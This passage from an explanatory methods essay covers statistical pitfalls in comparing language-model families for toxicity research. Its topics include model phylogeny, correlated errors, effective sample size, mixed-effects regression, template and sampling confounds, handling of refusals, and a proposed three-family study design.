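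The method correctly reconstructed how five descendants of Mistral were related. Among 111 open models, it also grouped the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families clearly, but it mixed Pythia with OPT and Falcon, which come from other developers. Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same web collection, Common Crawl. Models from different developers may therefore be less independent than they appear.

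Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM DNA* that four characters reveal little about a whole sentence. They compare the meaning of complete responses to 600 prompts. Their tree of 305 models from 153 organizations includes relationships that the developers had not documented. A toxicity study could use either method to check its choice of families, provided the prompts are neutral. Similarity on toxic prompts would partly measure the toxicity being studied.

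Models from unrelated developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On another, they did so 60% of the time on average, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, or a similar size. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

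Some of the agreement between models' mistakes comes from the questions, since a surprising event will mislead any forecaster and a tempting wrong answer will attract most models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer is. A toxicity study also needs to measure how similar related models are in their probe scores and toxicity, and shared mistakes are only indirect evidence of that.

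### How little a few models can establish

For n independent models, a correlation between probe scores and toxicity is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value exceeds

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the usual two-sided threshold of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The last column of the table shows how strong the true correlation must be for a study to have about an 80% chance of finding a significant one.

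| Independent models | Significant above | Usually detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | – |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Related models count for less. Suppose there are n models in families of m models each, and two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ₁ in their probe scores and ρ₂ in their toxicity. The effective number of models is then roughly

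n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ₁ ρ₂)

Eighteen models in three families of six, with both correlations at 0.7, count as about 18 / 3.45 ≈ 5 independent models, which raises the threshold from 0.47 to about 0.88. Adding more versions of Llama helps very little, because each one's results mostly duplicate the others'.

### Comparing changes within a family

A base model and its tuned version usually share their size, width, tokenizer and pretraining data. Subtracting the base model's probe score and toxicity from those of the tuned model therefore removes much of the difference between families. Correlating the resulting changes also removes the average effect of tuning. That average effect could by itself explain most of the correlation across models in the toxicity study by Waldis and colleagues.

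Lu and colleagues report enough figures to do this for their syntax test.

| Pair | Change in probe accuracy | Change in answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.105 | −0.084 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.028 | +0.063 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.187 | −0.063 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.208 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.063 | −0.093 |

The changes in probe accuracy and answer accuracy have a correlation of −0.12, so the pairs whose probes lost the most accuracy did not tend to lose more accuracy in their answers. With five pairs and 48 sentences, only a very strong relationship would have shown up. The method also can't separate the effects of tuning, which may make a model more polite, teach it to refuse and change its activations at the same time.

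### Leaving out or resampling families

Repeating an analysis without each family in turn shows whether a single family produces the result. In the main comparison by Lu and colleagues, probes were on average 0.21 more accurate than the models' answers. This gap is 0.25 without Gemma, 0.22 without Llama and 0.15 without Qwen. It remains whichever family is left out, but its size depends considerably on Qwen. Lu and colleagues performed this check only for the accuracy of the answers, which doesn't show how the gap changes.

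Yax and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from the similarities between models, each time training on all families but one and testing on the one left out. This kept their method from doing well just by identifying a model's family and predicting that family's usual score. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real scores.

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and repeating the analysis on each sample. The choice of what to resample determines which variation the interval measures. Choo and colleagues resampled scenarios, so their intervals show how much the results might vary with other requests, but not with other models. To generalize to new families, a researcher has to resample whole families. With three families, only ten different samples are possible, and one draw in nine contains the same family three times, so the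 resulting interval is hardly usable.

### Mixed-effects regression

A mixed-effects regression allows for groups in the data without estimating a separate, unconstrained value for each. For the toxicity of models, a simple version is

toxicity = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + β₂ · tuned + u(family) + error

Here "tuned" is 0 for a base model and 1 for a tuned model, and u(family) is a shift shared by all models in a family. The regression assumes that these shifts come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, which pulls the estimated shifts for families with few observations towards zero. *DEPART* (2026), a multilingual comparison of seven models, uses random effects for this shrinkage because hundreds of separate terms would overfit.

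The effect of size can also differ between families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages. On questions whose answers don't depend on the region, scores rise by about 2 percentage points with each doubling in size in Qwen 3, and by about 6 in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Qwen 3 8B scored 60.1%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 56.7%. A regression on size alone would mix these family differences with the effect of size, so Romanou and colleagues give each family its own intercept and slope. They warn that a regression without these terms treats related results as independent and produces uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

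The researcher still has to choose the right groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses its own flawed first attempt to show how much this choice matters when ranking six models.

Regression cannot make up for having too few families. With three families, the 95% confidence interval for the spread of the family effects runs from half to six times the estimate. Testing each model on 22,000 prompts instead of 1,000 makes the figures for those models more precise but adds no information about how families differ in general.

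### Templates, sampling and refusals

Chat models use a template, a set of markers showing where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. If only the tuned models are given the template, the comparison with base models mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the markers. Yax and colleagues analysed chat services separately because these services add markers, so the models no longer continue the same text. A researcher with open weights can run the tuned models with and without the template and measure the difference. Probes should use activations only from the prompt's own tokens, since the last token of a template varies by family.

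Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Romanou and colleagues turned this on in the families that support it, while Choo and colleagues turned it off in Qwen 3. Either choice is reasonable, but results from the two settings aren't comparable.

Sampling settings affect EMT. If a model always picks the most probable token, its 25 continuations of a prompt are identical, so the highest score equals the average. More random sampling makes the continuations more varied and usually raises the highest score. Differences between developers' default settings may therefore create a difference in EMT between families. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had to use the defaults because several providers don't let users set the randomness. Some providers also counted hidden reasoning towards the length limit, which cut off answers until the experimenter raised the limit.

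Shared random seeds are another possible confound. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable links between one model's errors on different questions when the answers were independent draws, but did find links when all questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Using a new seed for every prompt avoids the shared-seed problem.

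*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates separate effects for 54 models and for 13 scaffolds, the software that runs a model on a task. A toxicity study could similarly separate the effects of model and procedure by running every model with every template and sampling setting, then checking whether the model families always rank in the same order.

Refusals are harder to standardize because model families decline in different ways. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* pressured models to write something unkind, Claude Opus 4.7 refused and offered an alternative in 91% of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12%. Without pressure, both models often asked a question instead of answering, and a search for refusal phrases would miss those responses.

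Deleting refusals creates a new bias. Suppose half the prompts are mild and lead to an EMT of 0.3, while the other half are severe and lead to 0.7. A model that continues all of them scores 0.5. A second model is equally toxic whenever it continues but refuses the severe prompts, so without its refusals it scores 0.3 and looks much safer. A fair comparison uses only prompts that both models continue, with the same number of continuations from each. The refusal rate is a separate result. For stock phrases, the researcher can remove just the phrase and score the rest.

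### A design for three families

To test whether models that encode insults more strongly write fewer of them, a researcher could choose one model of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of at least 32 billion from each of three families: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Including the base and tuned versions of each gives 12 models in six pairs.

She writes 1,000 pairs of unfinished comments that differ only in whether they contain an insult. Half of the pairs contain profanity in both versions, so profanity doesn't predict the label. The two versions of each pair have the same number of tokens under each of the three tokenizers, and people check the labels. She splits the pairs by topic and by insult into sets for training, layer selection and final testing. Each model continues every prompt 25 times, and the same classifier scores all the continuations.

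| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Probes read topic, length or vocabulary | Text-only classifier, tested on unseen insults | It scores as well as the probes |
| The probe or the choice of layer fits noise | Labels swapped within pairs, full procedure repeated | Swapped runs often score as high |
| One architecture preserves words better | Probes on an untrained copy of each model | Untrained copies show the same family differences |
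| The prompt alone predicts the output | Probes that predict one model's toxicity from another's activations | They do as well as probes on the model itself |
| Tuning changes both measures separately | Correlation between the changes within pairs | It is close to zero |
| Size or a single family produces the result | Two sizes, and each family left out in turn | The result disappears or reverses |
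| Templates or sampling settings differ | Every model run under every setting | The order of the families changes |
| Refusals lower toxicity | Only prompts that all models continue | The difference disappears |
| The model doesn't use the information | Insult directions removed, with random changes of equal size | Both changes have the same effect |

Suppose tuning raises the average probe score by 0.02 in OLMo, 0.04 in Llama and 0.07 in Qwen, and lowers EMT by 0.18, 0.25 and 0.31 (invented figures). The families rank in the same order on both changes, as the hypothesis predicts. But three families can be ranked in only six orders, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six even if the two changes were unrelated. If the rankings still matched with a fourth family, that probability would fall to 1 in 24, and with a fifth to 1 in 120.

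The design has more power within each model, where 2,000 prompts give precise results. The researcher can test whether removing the insult directions makes one model write more insults than a random change does, then repeat the test in the other 11. Agreement among all 12 would establish the effect in these models. It would be weaker evidence about a family she had not tested, because the 12 models come from only three developers.
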